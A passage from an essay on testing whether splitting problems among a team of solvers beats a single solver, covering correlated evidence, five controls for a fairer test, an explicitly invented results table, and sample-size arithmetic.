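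The bakery's plan shows why this is difficult. Suppose three workers each find a sign of strong demand, and each sign is three times as likely if the shop will succeed as if it will fail. Starting from even odds, three independent signs raise the chance of success to about 96 per cent. But if all three signs reflect the same temporary building site across the road, together they provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only 75 per cent. Each worker can therefore be right while the person who combines their reports is much too confident. In mathematics, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from proved statements is just as certain when two of those statements have the same source.

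Defenders of mathematical tests can still reply that a method that fails on mathematics need not be tried on anything harder. This is a sensible way to save effort when the cause of the failure would also affect other tasks, as when workers can't understand each other's notes. It is less convincing when the team fails because the solo solver was already nearly perfect or because each step of the problem depended on the one before. Results on financial analysis and reading tasks suggest that a method can do poorly on mathematics and still be useful elsewhere.

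### Controls for a fairer test

An experimenter can reduce the bias of a mathematical test considerably with five controls.

1. Someone who has not seen the solution writes the split.
2. The solo arm's budget includes what the team spends on splitting, checking and combining.
3. The experimenter reports routine problems separately from problems that depend on a key idea.
4. Graders read the traces as well as the answers, at least for a random sample of the correct ones.
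5. The same team also attempts a non-mathematical task, with the same limits on each worker.

The third control matters because problem sets usually mix both kinds of problem. This table uses invented numbers to show what an average can hide.

| Invented example | Problems | Solved by solo arm | Solved by team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine problems | 80 | 48 (60%) | 64 (80%) | 20 |
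| Problems that depend on an idea | 20 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 0 |
| All problems | 100 | 52 (52%) | 68 (68%) | 16 |

The whole gain comes from routine problems, so the bottom row alone would give the misleading impression that splitting helps a good deal with mathematics in general. On a set with 20 routine problems and 80 that depend on an idea, the same team would gain only 4 points.

The zero gain is also uncertain. With 20 problems in the group and a success rate of 20 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points either way if the two arms' results are independent. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 490 problems, or fewer if both arms tend to fail on the same ones. The experimenter also has to sort the problems before either arm attempts them. If the experimenter classes problems as "depends on an idea" because the team failed them, the gain in that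 group will be close to zero whatever the team can do.

The non-mathematical task is the hardest control to arrange, because it needs a known answer. Old business plans have known outcomes, but good plans sometimes fail through bad luck, and a model may recognise the company. It is more practical to plant a mistake in a realistic plan, such as wages that don't cover the opening hours used in the sales forecast, so that the experimenter knows what a good review should find. If the mistake is an inconsistency between two sections, no worker can find it by checking either section alone, so the test shows whether the team can notice a problem hidden by the way it divided the work.
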